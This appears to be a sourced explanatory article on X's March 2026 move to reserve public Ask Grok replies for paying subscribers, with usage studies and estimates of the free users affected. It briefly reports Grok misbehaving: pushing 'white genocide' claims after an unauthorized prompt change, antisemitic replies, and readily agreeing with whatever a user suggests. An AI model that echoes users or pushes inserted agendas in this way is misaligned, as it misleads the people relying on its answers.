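# X's March 2026 restriction of Ask Grok replies to paying subscribers

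## Grok, X's paid plans and the arrival of public tagging

Around 12 March 2026, the social network X limited Ask Grok, the feature for putting public questions to its chatbot, Grok, to subscribers on two of its paid plans, Premium and Premium+. Until then, anyone with an account could tag "@grok" in a post with a question and usually get an answer in the same thread. Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026), published the same day, reports that X made the change quietly.

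Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022. In March 2023, he and 11 researchers founded xAI, the AI company that makes Grok. The two businesses formally had separate owners until 28 March 2025, when xAI bought X's parent company in an all-stock deal that valued X at $33 billion and xAI at $80 billion. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, about five weeks before the restriction. xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) in October.

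### From a subscribers' chatbot to a free one

Grok began as a paid product. xAI previewed it to a small group of X subscribers in November 2023 and announced that the finished version would be available only on Premium+, the most expensive plan. Musk extended it to ordinary Premium subscribers in late March 2024.

Later that year, X began a trial of Grok for free users in selected places, with a limit of ten questions every two hours and three image analyses a day. Tech.co's *X Offers Free Grok AI Plan to Select Users* reported that participants needed an account at least a week old with a phone number attached. On 6 December 2024, X opened Grok to free users in general, again with a limit of ten messages every two hours. Users could still talk to Grok only in private chats and could not call it into a public thread.

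The next model, Grok 3, also went from paid to free access, but faster. xAI released it on 17 February 2025 to Premium+ subscribers and to buyers of SuperGrok, a subscription that xAI sells separately from X's plans. Within hours, X raised the US price of Premium+ from $22 to $40 a month. Three days later, xAI let free users try Grok 3 for what it called a short time, but it never withdrew that access.

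### When tagging opened to everyone

Public tagging arrived less than three weeks after Grok 3. The German technology site heise online tried it on 7 March 2025, and its article *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* presents it as a new option for X users in general, on a service that had already been free for some time. The only extras it lists for subscribers are special personalities, such as a deliberately abusive "Unhinged" mode. Part of the article relies on Grok's description of itself, which is a weak source. According to that description, a user could continue a public conversation by replying without a new tag, but Grok did not respond when heise tested this.

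*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), a study of 169,137 tagging requests and their answers, also takes 7 March 2025 as the first day. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, instead reports that xAI made the "@grok" feature available to all users in early August 2025, with tighter limits for those who did not pay.

The August date looks like a mix-up between the feature and the model behind it. Mei and colleagues cite a single news article for it, whose title refers to "limited" free access to Grok 4, the model that xAI had released in July. Ground News' summary under the same title, *Why xAI Is Giving You 'Limited' Free Access to Grok 4* (2025), covers the opening of Grok 4 on 10 August and doesn't mention tagging. xAI's own announcement, as quoted by Social Media Today, doesn't mention it either. It says "Grok 4 is now free for all users worldwide!" and then explains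 how to choose between the "Auto" and "Expert" modes, which are settings in the chat window. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI opens Grok 4 access to free tier* (2025) also describes xAI removing a paywall from a model.

Data on who tagged Grok that spring also support the earlier date. In Bobek and colleagues' sample from 7 March to 28 May 2025, only 11% of the users who tagged Grok once and 13% of those who tagged it more than once had a verified account. Verified accounts have a check mark, which usually comes with a paid plan. If X had reserved tagging for subscribers until August, nearly all of these users should have had check marks. Mei and colleagues found check marks on about 20% of the taggers they sampled between August and November, so the share was higher after tagging supposedly opened to free users than before. Check marks are only a rough guide to who pays, and the two teams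 drew their samples differently, but neither problem could plausibly explain such low shares if tagging had required a subscription. Free users could very probably tag Grok from March 2025.

"@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the chatbot in the six months after tagging began, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*. Landymore's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes* describes the phrase as a meme that spread beyond X.

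The limits for free users are less clear. When Grok 4 opened in August, Musk spoke of a small number of queries a day, while Ground News put the allowance at around five to ten messages per 12 hours. These limits applied to the chat. On tagging, Mei and colleagues note only that xAI did not disclose the limits.

Until January 2026, xAI had released each new feature either to paying customers or to everyone at once, and had not later restricted access. It first did so on 9 January, when it limited image generation on X to subscribers (Bloomberg, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). Text answers stayed free. Wack and Warren (2026), who collected tagging requests from January and February 2026 for *Fact-check?*, note that X did not restrict replies to subscribers in those months.

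### How a tag becomes an answer

A user tags Grok by including "@grok" in a post, either a new one or a reply. About four in five of the requests that Bobek and colleagues collected were replies in existing threads.

The model therefore has to receive the post above the tag, and often more of the thread, to understand what a user is asking. A user may ask "Is this true?" without saying what "this" is, and Mei and colleagues observed that some users write only "@grok". In one exchange in *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), a collection of more than a million posts from public Grok threads, a user asked why "they" were restricting "the accounts", without naming anyone. Grok's answer dealt with X's compliance with Turkish law, which was the subject of the earlier posts.

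Along with the thread, the model receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorized change had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated threads. The Verge's report, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, treats the instructions for Ask Grok separately. The company's page on the code-sharing site GitHub still lists a collection of prompts that SpaceXAI says covers both its chat assistant and the @grok bot on X.

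In its 2025 instructions for Ask Grok, xAI told the model to reply in the language of the question, use no more than 750 characters, leave out formatting marks, express uncertainty when unsure of an answer, and not mention that it was replying to a post. The instructions also included the line "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." Another told the model to treat the results it had been given as a first-pass internet search, not as its own beliefs. That last instruction implies at least two stages. A search first retrieves material from the web or X, and the model then writes the public reply with that material available.

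These published prompts are a guide to Grok's design, but they may not match what was running on a given day. In July 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who follows language models closely, pointed out that xAI had blamed a burst of antisemitic replies on a line in Grok's system prompt that appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand.

Finally, Grok's own account posts the text as a reply to the person who tagged it. Anyone who can see the thread can read the reply, answer it or tag Grok again with a follow-up. Mei and colleagues spot-checked Grok replies that had disappeared and found that in most cases the tagging post was gone too.

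Many tags went unanswered even when the feature was free. Between August and November 2025, Mei and colleagues counted one Grok reply for every 1.6 posts that mentioned "@grok", a response rate of about 62%. Some users may have mentioned the account without wanting a reply, and free users may have reached their limits. The study does not separate these causes. A single unanswered tag is therefore poor evidence of a paywall.

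Grok replied quickly when it did answer. Bobek and colleagues measured a median delay of 2.68 minutes between tag and reply in the spring of 2025. Wack and Warren, writing in October 2026, say answers typically arrive in a matter of seconds, but that description is less precise than a median and covers only requests to check a post. The earlier sample included requests of every kind, including those for jokes and pictures, so the two findings are weak evidence that Grok got faster. In the 2025 sample, people took much longer to tag Grok than it took to reply, typically tagging it more than five hours after the thread had begun.

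### The public reply and the private chat

Users can also ask Grok questions privately, either in the Grok tab inside X or in a chat window opened with a button at the top right of a post. The answer may contain much the same information as a public reply, but when a user tags Grok publicly, the person who made the disputed claim and anyone who scrolls down can also see the answer.

An audience affects what people use a chatbot for. Migliarini and colleagues argue that users of a private assistant mostly want a task done, while people in a public thread also want to protect their reputation and help their side win. Mei and colleagues tried to measure something close to this by sorting interactions into ten roles. Grok was one side's advocate in 19.4% of them, a user's adversary in 12.2% and the judge of what was true in 11.2%, which together make up about 43% of the sample. They note that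 people in earlier studies of private chatbots asked a model to settle or argue a contested claim far less often. Much of this has no real equivalent in the Grok tab. A user can copy an answer from the tab into a thread, but it then appears under the user's own account, and other readers have to trust that the copy is complete.

Public Grok replies often reach few people. Half of those that Mei and colleagues tracked had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, and the median in the Bobek sample was 44. Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok may work more as a private resource than as a public intervention. That seems right for readers at large, but it understates the effect inside a small argument, where a couple of dozen viewers can easily include everyone involved.

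### The plans and their prices

X was selling three plans to individuals when it restricted Ask Grok. The US prices for Premium and Premium+ come from MacRumors' *X Moves X Pro Behind $40/Month Premium+ Paywall With No Notice* (2026), published two weeks after the restriction. Pluboard gives the same monthly prices. The table shows the October 2023 launch price for Basic, the cheapest plan.

| Plan | US price per month | Some of what it included |
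|---|---|---|
| None (free user) | $0 | Grok tab with usage limits; Ask Grok until March 2026 |
| Basic | $3 at launch | Post editing and longer posts, but no check mark |
| Premium | $8 | Check mark, higher limits on Grok |
| Premium+ | $40, or $33 if paid annually | Almost no ads, still higher limits on Grok, strongest boost for replies |

The notice that Grok began posting in March 2026 named only Premium and Premium+. Its wording therefore put Basic subscribers, who pay X every month, in the same position as people who pay nothing. For both groups, the cheapest way to regain Ask Grok was the $8 Premium plan.

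Prices outside the US varied widely. Pluboard reported that in Nigeria, Premium cost ₦7,600 a month and Premium+ ₦60,390, with a half-price offer on both at the time. Premium+ there cost nearly eight times as much as Premium, compared with five times in the US. Premium+ prices had also risen steeply in many countries in February 2025. The monthly price went from ₹1,750 to ₹3,470 in India and from ¥2,590 to ¥6,080 in Japan, according to Tech.co's *Elon Musk Hikes X Premium+ Plan Following Grok 3 Release*.

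## What X changed in March 2026 and how the limit has worked since

Starting on Thursday 12 March 2026, free users who tagged @grok under a post got a reply from Grok's account with a subscription notice instead of an answer. Pluboard recorded the wording: "Ask Grok is currently available to Premium and Premium+ subscribers only." An invitation to subscribe and a link followed.

Until 11 March 2026, Premium subscribers and users without a paid plan could both write "@grok is this true?" under a post and expect a public answer, usually within minutes. From 12 March, Grok answered only the subscribers, and users without a paid plan got the notice.

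The limit applied only to asking Grok questions, so anyone who could see a thread could still read the answers a subscriber got there. Free users therefore lost little in a large thread where a subscriber had already asked the question. In an argument between two free users, neither could ask Grok. The March reports don't cover follow-up questions, so it is unclear whether a free user could ask Grok for more by replying to an answer it had given a subscriber.

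### The routes left open

Free users could still ask Grok questions privately. They could use the Grok tab on X or Grok's own website, according to Pluboard and to Gogoi's *X Restricts Access To ‘Ask Grok’ to Premium Users*, an article on the gaming site GameRevolution. xAI also has apps for iPhone and Android. Its July 2026 product documentation page, *Welcome to Grok*, describes the website and apps as "free to start".

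X says on its help page that Grok is available in every country where X is, but xAI says in its consumer FAQ that free access to the Grok website and apps depends on the user's location. A free user in a country without free access to the website should therefore still have the Grok tab in X.

Both routes have usage limits, but neither company gives a figure in its current help pages. According to xAI's *FAQ*, last updated on 6 July 2026, free-tier limits cover text chat and voice and reset on their own schedule. X's December 2024 limit of ten messages every two hours may no longer apply.

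Asking Grok in private also takes more work, because users have to specify which post they mean and copy the answer back if they want others to see it. This is a small inconvenience for people who only want to check a claim, but it matters much more to people trying to settle a public dispute, whose opponents may not trust a copied answer.

### Which subscriptions counted

The notice's wording left out Basic subscribers, and other descriptions of the plans also suggest that the restriction applies to them. X's subscription FAQ treats Basic as a separate tier, and a July 2026 copy still lists it at $3 a month. Tech-ish, which compared the plans for readers in Kenya, lists Grok "with increased usage limits" as a Premium benefit and no Grok benefit under Basic. All of this evidence comes from wording, and no outlet reported that a Basic subscriber had tagged Grok and received the notice.

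In its FAQ, X uses "X Premium" for all three plans together and "Premium" for the middle one, so a report that "X Premium subscribers" kept Ask Grok may or may not include Basic subscribers. The March notice is clearer because it pairs Premium with Premium+, which only makes sense if both names refer to individual plans.

The notice seems to exclude subscribers to SuperGrok, xAI's own plan, unless they also pay for a plan on X. According to xAI's FAQ, linking an X account lets xAI see the user's X plan and grant the Grok benefits that come with it. The company describes no X benefits that come with SuperGrok. It is also unclear whether the notice excludes people who get a check mark through an employer. X gives these check marks to affiliates of what it calls Verified Organizations, who don't need to buy their own plan.

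Users who wanted to pay to get Ask Grok back needed a confirmed phone number, which X requires of all subscribers. X also doesn't sell its plans in every country, so free users in the excluded countries couldn't buy the feature, though they kept the Grok tab. X refuses refunds even when a subscription feature becomes temporarily or permanently unavailable, except where the law requires them or a subscriber moves to a higher tier. Someone who subscribed in March only to tag Grok therefore took the risk that X would change the rule again.

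### How far the early reports can be trusted

The coverage contains two kinds of evidence from Grok's account, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

The subscription notice closely resembles a message from January 2026, when X limited image generation to subscribers. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* (2026) quotes that message, which began "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers" and invited users to subscribe to "unlock" the features. The similar wording suggests that staff wrote both texts in advance and that the system posts them automatically when an account lacks the right plan. If so, the notice is good evidence of how the system treated free users, and it is the closest thing to an official statement that X made.

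The other is a reply that Grok wrote to a user who had asked about the change. It began "Yes, that's correct" and repeated that only Premium and Premium+ subscribers could now summon Grok in threads. The reply agrees with the notice but adds almost nothing to it, although Pluboard presents it as confirmation. Grok writes such replies from the thread and from search results, and a language model can easily agree with what a user has just suggested. Grok had also apparently been wrong about this feature before, when heise online tested its description of follow-up questions in March 2025.

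The two main descriptions of the change disagree about whether X announced it. Pluboard and Landymore, writing for Futurism, both call the change quiet, while Gogoi writes that X announced it. Gogoi's only evidence is the "Yes, that's correct" reply, which the Indian news channel CNBC TV18 had reposted and which is almost identical to Pluboard's quotation. Gogoi seems to have mistaken a post from X's chatbot for an announcement by X. None of these outlets quotes anyone at X or xAI about the restriction, so "quiet" is the better description.

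Several articles repeat one another. Newser's *Musk's New Grok Move Is a 'Sign of Desperation'* (2026) summarizes Landymore's piece. Hüseynzadə (2026), in *The function to ask questions to the aGrok chatbot in X*, reports the change and the two prices without naming a source. The evidence for the restriction therefore comes mainly from Pluboard and Landymore, who each describe the notice. Their accounts establish that X began turning free users away, but they don't show whether every free user in every country got the notice from the first day.

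The date of the change is slightly less certain than the change itself. Pluboard says only that the limit "appears to have taken effect on Thursday". Landymore's article, online by Monday 16 March, places the start in the previous week, which is consistent with this. Neither mentions a gradual rollout, but X could have started with a small group of accounts a day or two earlier without either source reporting it.

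The companies' help pages don't clarify any of this. A June 2026 copy of X's page on Grok directs users to the Grok icon in the navigation bar and doesn't mention tagging. X's subscription FAQ doesn't mention Ask Grok either, although X keeps the complete list of plan features on a separate page. xAI's consumer FAQ refers questions about Grok on X to X's help center. In its other FAQ, xAI says it provides the Grok service on X but has no operational oversight of X.

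This silence is weak evidence about the rule, because staff may have neglected the help page. The page still describes Grok as an "early version", and staff had apparently not added tagging to it in the 15 months since the feature arrived. But the silence fits other cases in which Grok's posts took the place of a company statement. Nolan (2026), reporting on the January image limit for Fortune, also cited a Grok post as the announcement. CTech, an Israeli technology site, reported that users unhappy with tighter limits on Grok's image and video tools criticized xAI's "complete silence beyond Grok's automated replies".

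### The "high demand" errors of April 2026

About six weeks after the restriction, many Grok users began to see another message inviting them to pay. The message, headed "High Demand", said that Grok was under heavy usage, suggested "Upgrade your plan for priority access and better performance", and offered a free trial of SuperGrok. *Why Grok shows "High Demand" and how to fix it* (2026), a guide published on 24 April by a web developer who follows changes to X, includes the full text.

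The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Grok Users Report Ongoing Connection Errors Amid High Demand* (2026), a reprint of a Men's Journal article, quotes a user who wrote on 23 April that Grok had been unusable at all hours for three days. Another user got one answer and then an error on the second message. The article says the problem began around 21 April, but that date came from Grok, as did the article's main explanation. The users' complaints do point to the same few days.

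Paying users got the message too. The developer, a Premium subscriber, occasionally saw it in Grok's Android app, though resending the question immediately usually worked. International Business Times Australia's *Grok Service Outages Spark Frustration in 2026* (2026) also reports trouble among subscribers, with free users and those on cheaper plans worst affected because xAI served higher-paying customers first when capacity ran short. It describes similar incidents in January, March and early April. However, the article quotes nobody and doesn't attribute its claim about priorities to a specific company statement.

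On X and Reddit, some users suspected that the errors were meant to sell subscriptions. One complained that if the company wanted to require a subscription, it should say so openly and stop blaming high demand. They had some grounds for suspicion, since the error message offered an upgrade, xAI's status page showed the service as "fully operational", and the company gave no explanation. But the errors also interrupted people who had already paid, which weakens the case for a sales motive. The Men's Journal article found no evidence that xAI caused the errors on purpose.

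The developer suggested several ordinary causes. X had begun using Grok to read and classify posts for its main timeline, and to sort posts into more than 75 topics for its new custom timelines. xAI was also leasing some of its graphics processors, the chips that run models like Grok, to the company behind Cursor, an AI code editor. All of this would leave less computing power for conversations. Neither X nor xAI had given a reason, so these were guesses, but they make a real shortage plausible.

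Most likely, Grok was short of capacity in April and xAI used the error message to sell upgrades. A company that can't answer everyone has an obvious reason to serve paying customers first and tell the others that they can pay. The status page is weak evidence against this, because a service can be running normally by its own measures while turning away some requests.

The April reports show that xAI was by then offering paying users better access when Grok was busy. They concern the private chat in Grok's apps, on its website and inside X. None describes someone getting the "High Demand" message after tagging Grok in a public thread, so they don't show how X was applying the March limit at the time.

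### From a fixed limit to one for busy times

Wack and Warren describe a looser rule for tagging as well. In a footnote to their study of fact-check requests, dated 14 October 2026, they write that Grok's responses are currently limited to X Premium subscribers "at times of high demand". They don't say when this rule began or how they learned of it.

With a fixed limit, X has to check only whether the person who tags Grok has the right plan, while a limit that depends on load also requires X to check how busy Grok is. The difference affects only free users.

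| Who tags Grok | Fixed limit, as in the March notice | Limit at busy times, as Wack and Warren describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Free user at a quiet time | Subscription notice | Answer |
| Free user at a busy time | Subscription notice | No answer |
| Premium or Premium+ subscriber | Answer | Answer |

For a free user, a limit that depends on load is more generous than a fixed one but less predictable. The same question might get an answer early in the morning and none in the evening, and users can't see in advance how busy Grok is. If a major news event sends many people to Grok at once, free users could lose access when doubtful claims are spreading fastest. The lower X sets the threshold, the more often this would happen, so the rule could range from almost a fixed limit to nearly full access for free users.

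The simplest explanation for the two descriptions is that X introduced a fixed limit in March and relaxed it later. The March notice did not mention demand, unlike the April error message. Landymore, writing several days after the change, also described a general refusal, with Grok no longer taking free users' questions in posts.

It's also possible that the limit depended on load from the start. Grok may have been so busy in mid-March that free users were refused for days, which would fit the word "currently" in the notice. No outlet reported trying a free account at different hours, which would have revealed this. The footnote may instead be mistaken. Wack and Warren cite nothing for the claim, and they could have seen the "High Demand" message in the private chat and assumed that it applied to tagging.

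A later relaxation seems the most likely of these, but not by much. Another small hint is that Wack and Warren write in their main text, in the present tense, that Grok "responds to most user queries". Most people who tagged Grok in 2025 had no check mark, so this would probably be false under a strict paywall unless free users had largely stopped tagging it. But Wack and Warren may have been thinking of January and February, when they collected their requests and everyone had access. If X did relax the rule, it did so between mid-March and mid-October 2026, and the evidence doesn't narrow the date further.

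Someone could find out how the rule works now by tagging Grok every hour for a week or two from both a free account and a Premium account, and recording whether each tag brought an answer, a subscription notice or nothing. No one appears to have published such a test.

Anyone who tried it would have to rule out other reasons for silence. *Grok not replying on X?* (2026), a January guide by the same developer, lists several that have nothing to do with payment. Most of them follow from the fact that Grok replies from an ordinary X account:

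- Grok can't see posts from a private account, so it can't answer tags in them.
- It can't reply under a post if the author has allowed replies only from accounts they follow and doesn't follow Grok.
- A user who has blocked Grok gets no reply. A user who has muted it gets the reply but no notification.
- Grok may stop answering when a back-and-forth in one thread becomes very long.

The guide, which predates the restriction by two months, also lists temporary server load as a cause. It advises people to wait about an hour before assuming no answer is coming. A free user who gets no reply therefore can't tell whether X has applied the limit, but one who gets the subscription notice can.

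### The subscription of October 2026

SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, changed the plans on 12 October 2026. Its launch post, *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), describes a single subscription that covers X's paid features, Grok, Cursor and Grok Bot, a set of AI agents that carry out tasks for the user. Moon (2026) reported the change for the technology site Engadget the next day, in *X bundles Premium, Grok and Cursor under a single monthly subscription*. The table combines the launch post with a 25 November copy of xAI's *Pricing*.

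| Plan | US price per month | AI usage | Some of what it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | Limited chat requests; posting and replying on X |
| Plus | $8 | Basic shared allowance | Check mark, fewer ads |
| Premium | $30 | 4 times Plus | Faster chat responses, stronger boost for replies |
| Super | $100 | 15 times Plus | Priority access at peak times |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 times Plus | Everything in Super |

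Neither document mentions tagging Grok in a thread. SpaceXSI says the shared allowance covers Grok models "in the Grok apps, the Grok tab on X, or Cursor", which leaves out public threads. This could mean that tagging requests don't count against a subscriber's allowance, or just as easily that the company didn't consider them when it wrote the post.

The new plan names make the March notice hard to apply. "Premium" was the $8 plan and is now the $30 one, while the new $8 plan is called Plus. If X kept the old wording, a new Plus customer would appear to have no right to Ask Grok, despite paying what a Premium subscriber paid in March and having the same kind of check mark. Wack and Warren's footnote doesn't resolve this, because they dated their paper two days after the launch, so "X Premium subscribers" almost certainly refers to the older plans.

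The line about priority at peak times is similarly unclear. It first appears under Super, at $100 a month. xAI lists it among general AI features, next to video length and response speed, and gives no sign that it applies to public tags. If it did, even subscribers on the $30 plan might not be guaranteed an answer when Grok is busy, which would be much stricter than the rule Wack and Warren describe.

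SpaceXSI told existing customers of X Premium, SuperGrok and Cursor that they could keep their current plan, price and features or switch to a new plan. Those who stayed on the old Premium or Premium+ should have kept whatever access to Ask Grok they had before. The new range doesn't include the $3 Basic plan, so the cheapest paid option for new customers is Plus. Plus probably includes Ask Grok, since it has the price and main features of the old Premium plan, but SpaceXSI hasn't stated this in the launch post or the price list.

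## Who tagged Grok and how many of them the limit shut out

The March limit probably shut out about four in five of the people who had been tagging Grok. That estimate depends on how often people used the feature and how many of them had a check mark, and the best figures for both come from two studies of its use in 2025, when Ask Grok was still free.

Mei and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Rutgers University, collected their data between 15 August and 17 November 2025. They used X's official data interface to count every post that mentioned "@grok" and every reply Grok posted, in all languages. For closer study, they also collected 500 of Grok's English replies a day, taking more from the hours when people tagged Grok most. With the posts above each reply, this sample contained 41,735 interactions and 142,895 posts.

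In the spring of 2025, Bobek and colleagues at the University of Giessen in Germany searched minute by minute for Grok's replies in all languages. They traced each reply to the post that had prompted it and kept the 169,137 pairs in which both posts were still available. Because both teams started from Grok's replies, their samples leave out anyone Grok never answered.

### How often people tagged Grok

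During Mei and colleagues' study, users mentioned "@grok" in an average of 23,194 posts an hour, or about 3.9 million a week. The median hour had 21,048 such posts, which would make about 3.5 million a week. Traffic varied widely. The hourly counts from the week before the study add up to about 5.9 million posts, and the team counted more than 7.1 million in the last seven days of August. Grok 4 had opened to free users earlier that month, and on 27 August Grok's account posted a marketing video that drew more than 78 million views. Mei and colleagues think the video may have caused the peak.

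Grok's response rate of about 62% seems to be an average of hourly rates, because dividing the average number of replies (13,088 an hour) by the average number of tagging posts gives only 56%. If so, Grok answered a smaller share of tags in busier hours.

People who asked Grok a plain question were more likely to get a reply. Wack and Warren found Grok's answers to 75% of the fact-check requests they collected from January and February 2026. They marked 10% as having no reply and couldn't tell whether Grok had answered the rest. Many of the unanswered posts in the 2025 count were therefore probably remarks about Grok or replies to it, not questions. Grok's median delay in answering the 2026 requests was 59 seconds.

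About half of posts tagging Grok were in English (51% in Mei and colleagues' count and 49% in Bobek and colleagues'). Spanish came next in both, with 6% and 9%. Japanese, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic each accounted for a few percent.

Only a small minority of X's users tagged Grok on any given day. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that X had 125 million daily mobile users in January 2026. The autumn average works out at about 557,000 tagging posts a day. Even if each had come from a different person, fewer than one in 200 of those daily users would have tagged Grok.

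Most people who tagged Grok were ordinary, established users. Mei and colleagues looked up the profiles of 31,111 of them and found that the median account had 184 followers and 4,884 posts and was nearly four years old. Bobek and colleagues report medians of about 3,000 followers, but these are probably averages, which a few very large accounts can raise. The same table gives a median of 18.46 likes for users with a single request, and a median of whole numbers must be a whole number or end in .5.

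The number of people who relied on Grok regularly is harder to estimate. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of the users in their data made one request and only 1.46% made five or more, and they concluded that adoption was "widespread but shallow". Their sampling makes that conclusion doubtful. They collected about 2,000 pairs a day, while Grok was posting about 314,000 replies a day by the autumn. Unless traffic was far lower in the spring, they saw only a small fraction of Grok's replies. Someone who had tagged Grok ten times could easily appear once, so some of the apparent one-time users must have been regulars.

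### What people wanted from Grok

Both teams found that people mainly used Grok to get information, with checking claims in second place. Mei and colleagues allowed each interaction to fall into several categories of use:

- General information: 51%
- Fact-checking: 21.7%
- Support for the user's own argument: 18.9%
- Debate with Grok: 13.5%
- Opinions and advice: 12.8%
- Creative requests: 12.4%
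- Criticism of Grok: 7.9%
- Questions about Grok or AI: 6.9%
- Questions about X or its users: 4.6%
- Praise for Grok: 3.9%
- Other: 2.4%

Bobek and colleagues classified each request under a single purpose. They counted 36.6% as requests for information, 17.8% as verification, 12.5% as debate and 9.9% as humor. Only 0.4% were harassment, such as asking Grok to "define woke for this idiot".

The ten roles that Mei and colleagues identified describe what Grok was doing in the conversation. Each interaction got one role.

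| Role | Share | What typically happens |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 34.6% | A user asks for a fact or an explanation |
| Advocate | 19.4% | A user asks Grok to back their side |
| Adversary | 12.2% | A user argues with Grok's position |
| Truth Arbiter | 11.2% | A user asks Grok to rule on a disputed claim |
| Creative Partner | 7.4% | A user asks for jokes, stories or games |
| Platform Guardian | 5.3% | A user praises Grok for correcting falsehoods, or asks it to reprimand someone |
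| Stooge | 5.0% | A user attacks Grok as a mouthpiece for Musk or the media |
| Platform Insider | 3.0% | A user asks about X or another account |
| Research Subject | 1.4% | A user asks Grok about itself |
| Advisor | 0.6% | A user asks for advice or an opinion |

Both teams used language models to sort the posts, then checked samples against human judgments. For Mei and colleagues' roles, agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough for the broad pattern, but the smaller figures depend heavily on how the categories are defined. For example, requests for opinions and advice make up 12.8% of uses, while the Advisor role accounts for only 0.6%. Perhaps many people who ask for "Grok's take" in a public thread want support.

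Some people asked Grok to settle disputes, such as whether a rumor was true or a picture was AI-generated. Others used it to gather evidence for an argument. One user repeatedly asked it to list anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time. When Grok's answer supported one person in a thread, others sometimes criticized it, and Grok often defended its answer, which could prolong the dispute.

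Politics accounted for 37% of the conversations in Mei and colleagues' sample. Grok played the Advocate in about 31% of interactions with people whose profiles stressed political identity or conservatism, well above the overall rate. With people whose profiles were about AI and ethics, it played the Creative Partner 34% of the time. Republicans outnumbered Democrats among those who asked for fact-checks, according to Wack and Warren's summary of a study by Renault and colleagues.

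### Estimating the requests shut out

None of these researchers knew who paid for X, so the estimate uses check marks instead. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 11% of the 93,579 users who made one request were verified, as were 13% of the 28,214 who made more, for an overall share of 11.5%. The repeat users averaged 2.68 requests each. If repeat users with and without check marks tagged Grok equally often, verified accounts made about 12% of all requests and other accounts made 88%.

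Mei and colleagues found check marks on around 20% of the users they looked up, so about 80% had none. This figure is better for the estimate because it is closer to March 2026 and covers the same months as the traffic count. The table shows the estimate using each share.

| Step | Calculation | 20% verified | 12% verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging posts a week | 23,194 × 168 hours | 3.9 million | 3.9 million |
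| Those from accounts without a check mark | × 80% or 88% | 3.1 million | 3.4 million |
| Grok's replies a week | 13,088 × 168 hours | 2.2 million | 2.2 million |
| Those to accounts without a check mark | × 80% or 88% | 1.8 million | 1.9 million |

The last row is the best measure of what free users lost, because many of their tags had already gone unanswered. It also fits the data better, because both teams counted check marks only among people Grok had answered. If traffic in March 2026 was similar to the previous autumn's, a strict limit would have deprived free users of about 1.8 million public answers a week.

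The estimate uses check marks, which don't match Premium plans exactly. It counts Basic subscribers as shut out and people with a check mark from an employer as having access, but these exceptions probably have little effect on the result.

Language could matter more, because Mei and colleagues took their 20% from English requests only, while Bobek and colleagues included every language. If English speakers are more likely to pay for X, 20% is too high for users as a whole, and the limit shut out more people than estimated. But the difference between the two studies could also mean that the share of paying users was growing. If it kept growing until March, the limit shut out fewer people than estimated.

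The biggest uncertainty is traffic in March 2026, for which no one has published a total. Weekly volume in August 2025 was at times nearly twice the study's average. Traffic in March may also have been unusually high because the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes users asking Grok whether material about the war was genuine. ASL19 runs Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service.

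The estimate also assumes that people kept their existing plans. Some free users presumably paid $8 to get Ask Grok back, though anyone who tagged Grok only occasionally had little reason to. If X later limited free users only at busy times, the number of blocked requests would have fallen further.

The number of people affected is less certain than the number of requests. Based on the autumn average, fewer than about 445,000 people without a check mark tagged Grok on a typical day, since some of them tagged it more than once. Many more would have tagged it at least once over a month, but neither sample can show how many.

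### How many of the lost answers were fact-checks

The estimated number of fact-checks that free users received varies more than fivefold, depending on what counts as a fact-check. Grok posted about 1.4 million English replies a week during Mei and colleagues' study. If 21.7% of those replies were fact-checks and 80% of the fact-checks went to people without a check mark, free users were getting about 250,000 English fact-checks a week.

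The last count before the limit, by Wack and Warren, is much lower. They took a 10% random sample of replies to posts in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and included "is this true", "is this correct", "factcheck this" or "fact-check this". The sample contained 47,899 replies, which implies about 57,000 such requests a week. If 80% came from people without a check mark, the limit would have blocked about 45,000 a week.

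Their phrases miss other common wordings, such as "is this real?", so 45,000 is probably too low for fact-checks in general. But the language model Wack and Warren used to judge whether people were sincerely asking classed 24% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question.

Other figures don't settle which estimate is right. Indicator reports an estimate of almost 1.4 million fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI service users could tag on X, between March and September 2025. That is about 46,000 a week, close to Wack and Warren's rate, and the researchers put it at 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. But *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) says that tens of thousands of users asked Grok for a fact-check every day, which fits the higher estimate better. The higher estimate is probably closer for fact-checking in a broad sense, while the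 lower one describes people who typed the familiar question.

### When only subscribers can call Grok into a thread

The limit has different effects on people checking a popular post and people arguing beneath it. Most of the plain fact-check requests were about popular or at least prominent material. Of the questioned posts still online when Wack and Warren collected them, only 15.5% were replies, and the rest had started threads.

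Several people often ask Grok about the same post. Even in Wack and Warren's one-in-ten sample, 18% of requests were about a post that another request in the sample had already covered, and the share among all requests must have been higher. A free user can still read the answer if one of the others is a subscriber. The table shows how likely this is, depending on how many people want to ask. It assumes that each person is equally likely to be verified and that a check mark means a Premium plan.

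| People who want to ask about a post | Chance that at least one can, if 20% are verified | Chance if 12% are verified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | 49% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 47% |
| 10 | 89% | 72% |
| 20 | 99% | 92% |

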